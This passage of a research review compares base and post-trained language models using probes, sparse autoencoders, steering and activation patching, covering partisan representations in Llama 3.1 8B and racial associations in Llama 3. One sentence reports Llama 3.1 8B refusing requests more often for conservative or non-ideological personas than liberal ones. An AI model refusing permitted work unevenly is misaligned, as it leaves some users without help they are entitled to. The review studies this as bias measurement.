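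Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The models had to remember which task belonged to which name in a list. During post-training, the accuracy of a probe refitted at every checkpoint changed differently from both the models' answers and the accuracy of a probe fitted once. A fixed probe alone would therefore give a misleading history of what the model represents.

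They also show why a probe that is right when the model is wrong doesn't prove that the readout lost information. Suppose a model always gives option A a score of 0, and gives option B −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always answers A. A probe of its internal state could be right every time the model is wrong, but B's score contains the same information. Laubrock avoids this mistake by using graded log-odds, since $d'$ in the example would be at its maximum and only the criterion would be wrong.

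### Changing the readout with 1,994 judgments

SFT may change a judgment because of the examples in its data. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and a sample of Apertus's, and found thousands of requests in each to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. This fits the repair of negation and the decline in authorship judgments, but it is only a correlation.

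To test the idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data. The training data for some versions also included 1,994 authorship judgments about German news texts. Depending on the version, the labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal texts come from an AI. Another version learned to judge the topic of the same texts. The table gives the $d'$ of the authorship answers, averaged over three training runs.

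| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Correct labels made the answers much better on three sets but worse than chance on the chat messages. The authorship training had mostly changed the readout. After all of that training, the probes at the text positions still transferred almost without loss, but at the answer position the loss on newspaper segments was 2.09 with correct labels, compared with 0.22 without added judgments.

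A probe trained on news texts in the original base model ranked the chat messages backward, because the style that marks an AI-written news article does not mark an AI-written chat message. After fine-tuning with correct labels, the model's answers to individual messages had a rank correlation of 0.68 with that probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after fine-tuning with random labels. Classifiers based on words or characters reached only 0.32 and 0.43. Fine-tuning had connected the model's answers to a signal that the base model already represented, and the answers still followed that signal on chat messages, where it was misleading.

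This shows that a small amount of data can set the direction of a readout. It doesn't explain the original decline, which did not appear after training on the 20,000 conversations without added judgments. Those conversations made up about 2% of the official data, and LoRA changes fewer weights than the official training did.

### Running the exchange on an attitude

Attitude questions have no correct answers, unlike questions about authorship or truth. Exchanging layers or internal states can therefore show which of them move one model's answer toward the other's, but not whether post-training made that answer better or worse.

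None of these exchange studies used attitude items, but the design applies to them with a few changes. OLMo 2 7B would be a suitable model because its developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The prompt could begin with "The following statement comes from a survey", then give a statement about abortion, ask whether the model agrees, and end with "Answer:". Without the opening line, there would be no token positions before the statement at which to exchange states. Each item needs a reversed version and both orders of the answer options, and the donor model must process exactly the same version as the recipient.

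The score is the lean, measured in standard deviations of each model's own answers. Only items on which the two models clearly differ are useful. The controls should be non-political statements on which the base model has an equally weak lean that post-training did not change. They would provide the near-chance control missing from the authorship experiments.

Suppose the lean is 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the chat model, which has 32 layers. The table shows invented results for inserting the chat model's states into the base model.

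| States inserted | Layer | Rewriting | Changed readout | Reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Statement | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| After the statement | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After the statement | 24 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All three explanations predict the same result at layer 24, because the difference has already reached the last positions. Only the lower layers can distinguish them, and even there the negated statements suggest that real models will show mixtures of the three. A strong effect from exchanging states before the statement would be the easiest to interpret, because abortion has not yet been mentioned at those positions and so the states there cannot contain a view on it.

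Free-text answers, such as the chat model's neutral response on abortion, need another method. Researchers could have each model write many answers using the other's key-value cache, as Loos and Eberle did, and count how often it takes a side. If the base model became neutral when given only the chat model's cache of the prompt, the neutrality would come from how the chat model had processed the question. If the base model still took sides, neutrality would require using the chat model's weights to write the answer.

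## Partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning

Tam claims that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B still represents partisanship but no longer uses it in its text. This is the most direct case for gating of a political attitude. The evidence comes from a probe, a sparse autoencoder and steering, all at layer 18 of 32.

### A partisan direction from congressional tweets

The partisan direction comes from Tam's earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror*. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the chat model, kept the vector at the last token of each tweet, and trained a logistic regression at every layer to predict the author's party. Tam chose layer 18, where the cross-validated AUC was 0.935. Later layers did slightly better, but Tam wanted enough layers left for steering to affect the text. A positive score on this direction means Republican and a negative score means Democratic.

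The probe can predict which party a tweet came from, but it's less clear what information it uses. *The Amplifying Mirror* doesn't compare the probe with a classifier that uses only word counts, so the probe may be relying on vocabulary. Unless the cross-validation kept each politician's tweets in the same fold, the probe may also have learned the writing habits of individual politicians.

Tam also asked the chat model directly which party had written each tweet, and it was right 64.4% of the time. An AUC of 0.935 would allow about 86% accuracy with a well-placed threshold, if the scores are normally distributed and the parties are equally common. Tam attributes part of the gap to tweets with no political content, such as a senator's yearly "Happy Festivus", but those tweets lower the AUC too. The chat model therefore seems to represent more about party than it uses in its answers. Tam did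 not ask the base model the same question, so it is unknown whether post-training caused this.

### What changed across 84 prompts

Tam then ran 84 prompts through both models. Most of the prompts Tam discusses are unfinished sentences about politics, but some are about everyday subjects such as breakfast or buying a car. A sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets represented each layer-18 state using 64 active features out of 32,768. Tam ranked the features by how much they helped predict party, read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each top feature, and found five features with recognizable political content.

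| Feature | Common theme of its top tweets | Party of the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration | 30 Republican |
| 19268 | Progressive legislation | 30 Democratic |
| 27699 | Republican opposition | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 12677 | Social justice, abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |

The two models differed on every measure.

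| Layer 18, 84 prompts | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of partisan scores | 1.753 | about 0.40 |
| The five policy features | active on a few prompts | inactive on all prompts |
| Distinct features active at least once | 706 | 244 |
| Average number of prompts per active feature | 7.6 | 22.0 |

The last row follows from the counts, since 84 prompts with 64 features each make 5,376 activations. The chat model repeatedly used a small set of features.

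For the steering experiment, Tam added one of six directions at a time to the layer-18 state while the models generated text. The directions were two of the policy features, three features for style or register, and the full partisan direction. Tam tested each at five strengths, from −6 to 6, on 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature at strength 6, the base model continued "DEI programs in the federal government are" with "a joke". With the progressive feature, it continued with "not only a moral imperative, but also a strategic necessity". Both times, the chat model's output described the programs as designed to promote diversity, equity and inclusion.

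### Why the average score is on the Republican side

The chat model's average score over the 84 prompts was 0.169, slightly Republican, which is surprising for a model whose answers are neutral and which other studies place on the left. To explain it, Tam split the score into the parts of the autoencoder's reconstruction. With $\hat{\omega}$ as the partisan direction, $b_d$ as the decoder bias, $z_i$ as the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ as its decoder vector and $\varepsilon$ as the reconstruction error,

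$$h \cdot \hat{\omega} = b_d \cdot \hat{\omega} + \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot \hat{\omega}) + \varepsilon \cdot \hat{\omega}$$

| Part | Average value | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bias | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.013 | 8% |

The decoder bias is the same whether the prompt is about abortion or steak. Tam interprets it as the approximate position of the average congressional tweet on the partisan direction. It therefore depends on the autoencoder's training data and cannot be a political response to a prompt.

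The features mostly cancel out. On a typical prompt, about 34 of them push the score toward the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it back by 0.191. Feature 32143 alone accounts for 79% of the net shift. Its top tweets cover subjects from the January 6 attack to fentanyl, but they share numbered points, cited statistics and formal language. Republicans wrote 18 of these tweets and Democrats wrote 2. Tam concludes that the feature represents a formal register, which post-training encourages and which happened to be more common in the Republican tweets.

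That is a convincing reason not to read 0.169 as a Republican attitude. Zero also has no special meaning on this scale, because the projection leaves out the probe's offset. The interpretation of feature 32143 is less certain. Its activation stays between 0.9 and 1.6, which would also fit a feature that responds to something all the prompts share, such as their last token. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the chat model's answers become less formal would help test the interpretation.

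The argument about register also weakens the comparison between the models. If writing style can change the partisan score, style may also explain some of the base model's much wider range, because a base model can continue one prompt as an op-ed and another as a recipe.

### Disconnected but not deleted

Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting the text the model produces. In Tam's terms, the chat model's neutrality is functional rather than structural. Tam compares this with earlier findings on toxicity, where preference optimization had bypassed a model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

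The steering results support part of this conclusion. Adding features from the chat model's dictionary to the base model produced text with the expected slant, so the two models seem to share these directions. Tam added the features at layer 18, so earlier layers could not have weakened their effect. The chat model's text must have failed to take on the slant because of the later layers, or because other information in the model's states outweighed the added features.

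However, the experiment was small. Tam generated 360 texts per model, which works out to one for each combination of six directions, five strengths and 12 prompts. None of the directions was random. The abortion example is also weaker than it looks, because the base model began with "a right, not a privilege" both with and without steering, and only the argument that followed changed.

Tam gives another reason for locating the cut after the representation: steering shifted the partisan score by the same amount in both models. But this follows from arithmetic. Adding $\alpha$ times a unit vector $\hat{d}$ to a state $h$ changes its score by

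$$(h + \alpha \hat{d}) \cdot \hat{\omega} - h \cdot \hat{\omega} = \alpha\, \hat{d} \cdot \hat{\omega}$$

The state cancels out, so the shift would be the same in any network, even an untrained one. Tam notes that the shifts depend only on this product, but treats their equality as evidence that the chat model's representation responds to steering. To test that, Tam would have to measure the score at a later layer, such as layer 24, with a probe trained there. If the shift persisted in the base model and faded in the chat model, the gate would be somewhere between the two layers.

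The earlier paper also suggests that post-training did not cut the connection completely. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered the same chat model along the full partisan direction on 150 prompts, with pushes of 15 to 30% of the hidden state's length. Pushed to the left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would "mean every American has comprehensive health insurance coverage". Pushed to the right, it called the program "a nightmare for taxpayers" and invented a quotation from a Republican congressman.

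The effect varied across prompts. Both pushes produced text against repealing Obamacare, and car-buying advice showed no partisan slant with either push. The paper presents examples instead of a count of how many prompts changed sides, but the examples show that a strong push along the partisan direction can still affect the chat model's text.

The size of the push may explain why the policy features had no such effect. The table gives the change in partisan score at strength 6.

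| Direction added | Change in partisan score |
|---|---|
| Full partisan direction | 12.00 |
| Anti-Biden rhetoric (9036) | 1.46 |
| Progressive advocacy (19268) | −1.28 |
| Style of tweets on energy, taxes and spending (25717) | 1.29 |
| Institutional voice (9202) | −1.16 |
| Formal discourse (32143) | 0.44 |

The anti-Biden feature moved the score only 12% as far as the full direction did. By the formula, a step of 6 along the full direction should change the score by 6, so these shifts seem to be on a different scale from the ranges above. If the chat model weakens partisan signals without blocking them, like the gate that multiplied everything by 0.1 in the invented example, a small push would have little effect but a large one would still work. Steering both models with the same direction at many strengths would show whether a stronger push is enough to move the chat model.

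### Signs of a change before layer 18

The base and tuned models had very different states at layer 18, although a gate above that layer should leave the states there roughly as they were in the base model. On an average prompt, the two models shared only 18 of the 64 features active in each, or 16% of all the features active in either. That is near the bottom of the range Galichin and colleagues found on tokens selected because the base and chat models differed there.

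The inactive policy features support the same conclusion. Layers above 18 cannot have made a feature inactive at layer 18, so something lower in the model must have changed. All three explanations could account for that change.

The features' numbers and the parties of their top tweets match those in *The Amplifying Mirror*, where Tam trained the autoencoder on the chat model, so the features are evidently active when the chat model reads partisan tweets. This supports Tam's claim that post-training didn't delete them. They were inactive only on the 84 prompts, which doesn't show that they are inactive in the chat model in general.

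Their activity in the base model is not strong evidence of partisanship either. The anti-Biden feature was active on the one prompt that mentioned the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The social justice feature was active on six prompts, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Tam doesn't list the Medicare for All prompt for either feature, yet the base model's continuation of it attacked the plan. So these features can't be the general cause of the slant in the base model's text.

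The exact zeros also don't establish Tam's claim that the features were off rather than weakened, because a TopK autoencoder sets even a weakened feature to zero once 64 others are stronger. The values before that cutoff would show which had happened. The autoencoder may also fit the prompts poorly, since Tam trained it on complete tweets and applied it to short prompts. On tweets, its active features kept most of the partisan signal, with an AUC of 0.911 compared with 0.935 for the full state.

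### Why the range might shrink anyway

Tam concedes that it is unclear what the base model's wider range means without a probe trained on that model. Rotation would make the base model's range look too small, so it is not the main worry.

A greater problem is variation that has nothing to do with party. A trained probe separates the average Democratic tweet from the average Republican one while avoiding directions in which tweets vary for other reasons. This made a big difference in *The Amplifying Mirror*, where the plain difference between the two averages had an AUC of only 0.715, or a $d'$ of about 0.8, compared with 2.1 for the trained probe. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has more than one dimension. The probe was fitted to avoid irrelevant variation in the chat model, and the base model's may lie in other directions. The base model's scores could then spread out more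 even if both models represented partisanship equally strongly.

Researchers could use held-out tweets to test whether a probe trained on either model also works on the other. If the chat model's probe separated the parties in the base model with an AUC near 0.93, that would directly support the claim that the direction survives post-training. The 84 prompts can't be used for this test because they have no party labels.

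The range could also be smaller because the chat model's internal states became more alike in every respect. The chat model used 65% fewer distinct features across all the prompts, including those on everyday subjects. Measuring the range along random directions, or along a direction for prompt length, would show whether it shrank more for partisanship than along other directions.

### Prompt format, token position and activation size

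The chat template could be one reason for such similarity. The Llama 3.1 template, which *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) prints in full, adds an end-of-turn marker and a header for the assistant's reply after the user's text. Every prompt in the template therefore ends with the same tokens, while a plain prompt ends with its own last word, such as "would" or "be".

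Tam's count of 5,376 activations implies one vector per prompt, presumably from the last token, as with the tweets. If only the chat model received the template, the study compared 84 nearly identical token positions in the chat model with more varied ones in the base model. That difference would likely give the chat model a narrower range, fewer distinct features and inactive policy features, even if tuning had not changed how it represents politics.

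The printed texts suggest that the prompt format affected the chat model's responses. In the comparison with the base model, the chat model responds to the abortion prompt with "A highly debated and complex issue", capitalized like the start of a reply. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the same chat model continues prompts as if they were text from a web page. It completed "Packing the Supreme Court would be" with "a disaster for American democracy", followed by an invented newspaper byline. Tam had removed the partisan component from the model's state in that example, so the model took a side without it. If the two papers used different prompt formats, much of the chat model's neutrality may depend on the prompt being formatted as a conversation.

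*Leveraging In-Context Learning* gives base and chat models the same prompt, including the template, so their inputs match. Using plain text for both models would make the comparison cleaner, and researchers should also look for the policy features on the words that name the subject. If the social justice feature is equally active on "Abortion" in both models and only the last token differs, post-training has not changed the representation of the text.

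Activation length also affects the results. A score is a projection, so shorter activations produce a smaller range of scores, and researchers should divide by activation length before comparing models. In the steering experiment, both models got pushes of the same absolute size. If the chat model's activations are longer, as they are in Gemma 2 2B, the same push is weaker relative to them. Relative to each model's own range of partisan scores, however, the push was more than four times as large in the chat model. By that measure, the chat model's lack of response is surprising and favors Tam's explanation.

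### Do forced-choice tests create the left lean?

Tam argues that the finding of neutrality is compatible with studies that place chat models on the left, including one in which Aldahoul and colleagues used surveys to measure a shift in three model families. A forced-choice test requires a position, and the model's default choices happen to match those the test counts as progressive. The lean disappears when the model is able to qualify its answers, which it does when given the chance.

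The effect of question format on the result is well established, but its direction varies. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) cites work in which models answered the same political test differently depending on whether they chose from fixed options or wrote open text. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison of Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 in which multiple-choice questions often led to neutral answers or refusals, while open-ended questions brought out more ideology. This is the opposite of what Tam's explanation predicts.

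Some of the lean in forced-choice tests comes from answering habits. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the format to cancel out these habits, and measured how often a model's most frequent answer pointed toward the libertarian left, where 0.5 is chance. On economic questions, models without an assigned persona scored between 0.50 and 0.71, so the lean was absent in one model and moderate in others.

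Open-ended writing is the most direct test. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 212 political issues and thousands of writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. They removed wording that favored a side, then had eight chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B, each write five responses to every prompt. Another language model classified the stance of each response.

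| Llama 3.1 8B, neutral requests | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Mostly favorable responses | 57 |
| Mostly neutral responses | 55 |
| Mostly unfavorable responses | 43 |
| Mostly refusals | 1 |
| No majority | 56 |

The model took a consistent side on 100 issues without being forced to choose. *IssueBench* includes 25 issues about crimes or hateful ideologies, where a consistent stance is unremarkable, but excluding them still leaves at least 75. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of 20 issues with data on American voters. The voters were volunteers on a website, and the issues may not be representative.

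Tam's abortion example still fits these results. GPT-4o-mini, one of the other models, was almost always neutral on the ethics of abortion but consistently favored gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions. Because a chat model can be neutral on one contested subject and take sides on another, prompts about the best-known partisan disputes may overstate its neutrality.

Other open-ended tests give less clear results. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models 24,717 writing prompts each before the Swedish election. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, but none clearly favored any party overall. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) criticizes questionnaires and cites a study that found a pro-Democratic bias in models' summaries of polarizing news articles.

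Refusals can also vary with a persona's ideology. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 21.2% of requests involving liberal personas, compared with 34.6% for conservative personas and 33.3% for personas with no ideology.

Forced choice can thus explain why a model that hedges on abortion picks a side in a survey, but it can't explain all of the left lean. The format also can't produce the lean on its own, because the base models in the survey comparison answered the same forced-choice questions and mostly stayed near the center.

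The explanation is also a problem for Tam's account of the mechanism. If the chat model has default positions that appear when it must choose, some political information reaches its answers. Röttger and colleagues found that this also happens when the request specifies a stance. When asked to write about an issue as something bad, Llama 3.1 8B consistently did so on 167 of the 212 issues. Any gate must therefore open and close depending on what the prompt asks for, so the model has to interpret the request first.

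### An experiment to separate gating from early reinterpretation

Researchers could distinguish the explanations by combining Tam's steering with model stitching. They would join layers 1 to 18 of either model to layers 19 to 32 of either model, add a policy feature at the junction, and give all four combinations the same plain prompt. Judges who don't know which model wrote the text would rate how much it differs between Republican and Democratic steering. The values in the table are invented and scaled so that the base model's difference is 1.

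| Layers 1–18 | Layers 19–32 | Gate in the upper layers | Early reinterpretation | Gate triggered by an early signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Base | Chat | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chat | Base | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Chat | Chat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the chat model's upper layers contain an independent gate, they should block the push whether the lower layers come from the base model or the chat model. If the reinterpretation happens early, the chat model's lower layers should be enough to make the base model's upper layers resist. If only the complete chat model resists, its upper layers probably depend on a signal that its lower layers learned to send, although a mismatch between layers from different models could produce a similar pattern. Pushing in random directions by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from general disturbance.

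The template should be added only afterward, to test whether it triggers the chat model's neutrality. The base model could then be given the same prompts in a short transcript of an assistant answering a user's questions. If it also became neutral and stopped responding to the policy features, reading the prompt as a conversation would be enough to explain what Tam observed.

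## Racial associations in Llama 3 before and after tuning

In Tam's account, post-training disconnects a representation of partisanship that remains in the model. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues for a change earlier in the model's processing. It compares base and chat versions of Llama 3 on stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, crime and unpleasantness. It argues that the chat model often interprets the words "black" and "white" as colors, so its safeguards against racist answers are not triggered. This is the main case for the view that an answer changes because the model interprets the words differently.

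### Asking for an association and asking about one

The behavioral experiment tested the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B with 9,232 prompts of two kinds. In implicit prompts, the model produced an association, for example by writing "black" or "white" after each of the words "wallet" and "revolver", using each color word once. In explicit prompts, the model judged an association, for example by rating from 1 to 5 how strongly it agreed that black is more related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Other items contrasted pleasant with unpleasant adjectives, or words for innocence with words for guilt. Each prompt had four variations in wording and word order.

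On explicit prompts, the share of responses that linked black with the negative item fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the chat model. On implicit prompts, it rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

A model without the stereotype should score 0% on explicit prompts, because it should reject every statement, but 50% on implicit prompts, because it has to pair the words somehow. The base model's 49.6% on explicit prompts is roughly what a model would get by agreeing at random. The drop to 8.1% therefore shows that post-training taught the model to reject such statements, but it doesn't show that the base model endorsed them.

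A weaker order effect could explain part of the rise on implicit prompts. For example, a hypothetical base model might lean toward pairing black with the revolver by 1 nat but prefer whichever color word comes first by 2 nats. If both orders are equally common, it pairs black with the revolver 50% of the time. If post-training cuts the order effect to 0.5 nats without changing the lean, that figure rises to 100%. Sun and colleagues varied the order but scored only the written answers, so their averages can't distinguish a stronger lean from a weaker order effect.

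Results from two other versions of the implicit prompts suggest how the chat model interpreted "black" and "white." When the prompt began by telling the model to treat the words purely as colors, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as without that instruction. When first names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the color words, the score fell to 38.5%. Because a refusal counts as unbiased, the lower score could reflect refusals, pairings of the negative word with the white name, or both.

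The result with the color instruction also raises the question of whether the 91.4% is about race. People associate the color black with mourning and menace, and a model could pair "black" with "sorrowful" for that reason. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. This is a reasonable standard for judging harm to readers, but the implicit score could then rise without any change in how the model represents Black people.

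### Race or color?

The patching evidence comes from the smaller 8B models. Sun and colleagues ran the implicit prompts through a model and stored its states at "black" and "white" after each layer. They asked the same model what "something" refers to, with "race" and "color" as the options. While the model processed this question, they replaced its state at "something" in layer 2 with one of the stored states. They chose "something" because the two answers were about equally likely without a replacement. If a stored state represents a racial group, inserting it should make "race" the more likely answer.

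For each answer, they averaged the change in probability over all $L$ layers from which the stored states came:

$$\Delta P_{\text{race}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\left(P^{\ell}_{\text{patched}}(\text{race}) - P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{race})\right)$$

The race-blind score is the difference between the two averages:

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

If the inserted states raised the probability of "color" by 10 percentage points and lowered that of "race" by 10, the score would be 0.2. A negative score means the states pushed the answer toward race.

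| Source of the inserted states | Chat, implicit | Chat, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| The same words after the color instruction | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| First names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the chat model, the ambiguous words on implicit prompts scored almost exactly the same as words the prompt defined as colors, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.944 across layers. Names scored far on the racial side, so the test can detect race in the chat model. This is good evidence that the 8B chat model represents "black" and "white" in the word-pairing task mainly as colors.

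Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's near-zero scores as a sign that it represents both meanings. If so, the chat model has lost the racial meaning.

### Describing the states in words

A choice between two words could miss other meanings, so Sun and colleagues also used SelfIE, a method in which a model generates a free-text description of one of its own internal states. As in the patching test, they inserted the state of "black" or "white" into a new prompt, but this prompt called for an explanation. They used GPT-4o to sort the descriptions into race, color and meaningless text, and checked the labels by hand. The table gives the average number of descriptions about race.

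| Model | Explicit prompts | Implicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 129.64 | 96.44 |
| Chat | 51.89 | 24.75 |

On implicit prompts, the chat model's states produced about 74% fewer racial descriptions than the base model's. This supports the patching result, using a method that clearly does elicit racial answers from the base model.

But racial descriptions also fell by 60% on explicit prompts, where post-training had nearly eliminated agreement with the stereotypes in the 70B model. The chat model gave fewer racial descriptions on explicit prompts than the base model did on implicit ones. A low number of racial descriptions therefore doesn't mean the safeguard will fail. The chat model may also write about race less often, whatever state it is describing. Comparing its descriptions of names such as DeShawn with the base model's would help to test this.

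SelfIE may also miss racial information that the states contain. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) searched for individual neurons associated with race in clinical texts, and it similarly acknowledges that it may have found only some of the relevant neurons.

### Putting the racial meaning back

If the missing racial meaning causes the biased pairings, restoring it should reduce them. To test this in the 8B chat model, Sun and colleagues took the internal states of "black" and "white" from the text "Race: black and white." and inserted them at the same words in the implicit prompts, ten consecutive layers at a time.

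| Association with black | Before | After inserting racial states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 90.0% | 57.5% |
| Negative adjectives | 100% | 75.0% |
| Guilt | 100% | 82.5% |
| Reported average | 97.3% | 71.2% |

Replacements in the early layers worked best. Those starting at layer 5, for example, reduced the link with weapons from 90% to 70% and matched the reductions in the table for the other two links. Replacements after layer 18 had little or no effect.

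This is the strongest evidence for the causal claim, but it needs a control that Sun and colleagues do not report. The inserted states came from a short text with a different structure, so inserting them could have disrupted the task. If the swap had made 55% of the answers random and left the others unchanged, the average would also have fallen from 97.3% to about 71%. States from "Color: black and white." would be a suitable control because they involve the same disruption without the racial meaning. If the score stayed near 97% with those states, the racial meaning would be the likely cause of the drop.

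The advantage of early layers is also less specific than it seems, because information about the two words may already have reached later positions by the middle layers, as in the exchange experiments.

In a second intervention, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B chat model on 431 examples that paired ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" with responses about race. They applied LoRA to the early layers, the late layers or all layers.

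| Layers trained | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 0.7% |
| 1 to 20 | 42.3% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| 21 to 32 | 58.7% | 15.1% | 17.4% |

The last column covers a separate question-answering test. Training all layers lowered explicit bias to 0.5%, but 16.8% of the responses on that test then gave no answer.

Training the early layers again worked better, although that group had 20 layers and the late group only 12. Training just the late layers still removed most of the excess over 50%, so changing how the model uses the words can also reduce the bias. The training data also covered more than the racial meaning of two words. One answer attributed unequal treatment at work to "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias", and a model trained on such answers could learn to avoid stereotypes directly.

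### Why a color reading would leave a safeguard inactive

Under gating, the chat model would still represent the racial meaning of "black". Sun and colleagues propose that this meaning triggers the safeguard. With "DeShawn", the chat model represents race, which triggers the safeguard. With "black" in a list of words, it represents a color, so the safeguard doesn't block the pairing. The safeguard may be a gate, but the biased answer results from the earlier interpretation of "black" as a color.

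The experiments measure only a change in the answers, so their evidence for the safeguard is indirect. To test for it directly, researchers would look for a feature that is active when the chat model avoids a stereotype about names. They would then check whether the feature is inactive for the color words and becomes active when they insert the racial states. If this feature is the safeguard, removing it should also bring the stereotype back for names.

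An inactive safeguard also can't explain why the implicit score rose. With the safeguard inactive, the chat model should behave much like the base model, which scored 64.1%. Something else must have added the other 27 points, such as a weaker order effect or a more consistent reading of the words as colors. Testing the base model with the color instruction would help distinguish these explanations. If it also scored near 90%, reading the words as colors would be enough to produce the higher score.

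No study seems to have repeated the comparison of internal states, but several later ones tested whether safeguards depend on how a prompt refers to a group. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions that gave too little information to choose between two people. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B declined to choose when the prompt used the label "Muslim" or the name "Mohammed", but gave a stereotypical answer about a person who "prays five times a day". In the open-weight models, bias was more than six times as high with indirect cues as with explicit labels.

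The pattern resembles the one in Llama 3 but complicates the explanation. To give a stereotypical answer about someone who prays five times a day, the model presumably has to connect the description with Muslims. If so, the safeguard failed even though the model had made that connection. The stereotype could instead be attached directly to the description. Vedula and colleagues also had to exclude race because people did not agree closely enough on which group the indirect cues for race described.

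*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found safeguards that depended on particular words. Models had to estimate how far to trust a stranger's report about a colored chip. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the report no weight in 46% of cases when the prompt described the stranger as Black and 9% when it said white. Its written reasons mentioned identity in 65% of the refusals to assess a "Black" person. In Spanish, they mentioned it in 70% of cases for "afrodescendiente" but never for "negro", which is also the word for the color. However, the model set aside reports from "Indigenous" people even more often (67%) and rarely gave identity as the reason. Written reasons are therefore an unreliable guide to what triggers the behavior, and the study did not examine the models' internals.

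### When the model does recognize race

The implicit score rose to 91.4% after post-training. It should have stayed about the same if post-training had left the association in place and changed only what the model is willing to state. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) takes this common view, and *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) attributes a similar finding to earlier work.

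Other tasks provide internal evidence for this view. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B approved applications at equal rates across 1,500 pairs of prompts, while a signal associated with race grew stronger from layer to layer. This looks like gating, although steering the model's decisions with that signal was unreliable. Both accounts could be correct for different prompts. A chat model might keep race from affecting a decision when it represents the words in the prompt as referring to race, but fail to do so when it represents them another way.

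Recognizing race can also increase its influence. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) gave ten matched pairs of base and chat models two résumés that stated each candidate's race. The advantage for Black candidates was 413% larger in the chat models than in the base models. Chat models therefore tended to favor Black candidates, even though they tended to pair the color word "black" with weapons.

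However, much of the 413% increase in the weight on race came from the chat models responding more strongly to the résumés in general. They also gave 235 to 352% more weight to qualifications, because the base models had barely responded to anything in the résumés. Relative to qualifications, the weight on race rose by only about 13 to 53%.

In OLMo 3 32B, Wang and colleagues found that the added effect of race was near zero in early layers and largest in the last layer. They measured only how far the state at the last token pointed toward one candidate's answer, so this result doesn't rule out an early change. An early layer could represent race differently after post-training without yet pointing toward either answer.

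### A question the base model may not be able to answer

The comparison between the two Llama models depends on the base model's race-blind scores, which hardly vary. Names scored −0.038 and words explicitly defined as colors scored −0.022, a difference of 0.016, compared with 0.534 between the same two conditions in the chat model. "DeShawn" has no color meaning, so a test that worked in the base model should have given it a clearly racial score.

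The scores are probably flat because the inserted states barely affected the base model's answers. They could also be flat because the model represents both meanings equally in every condition, but that is implausible for names. The base model may also put little probability on either answer. If "race" and "color" together had only 5%, the score could not move much beyond 0.05 in either direction. Behavioral comparisons should report this combined probability, which would reveal the problem.

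The difference between 0.188 and −0.022 is therefore weak evidence that post-training removed a racial meaning. The base model may also represent "black" as a color in these prompts without being able to report it. The chat model's scores still support the narrower claim that it treats the ambiguous words as colors.

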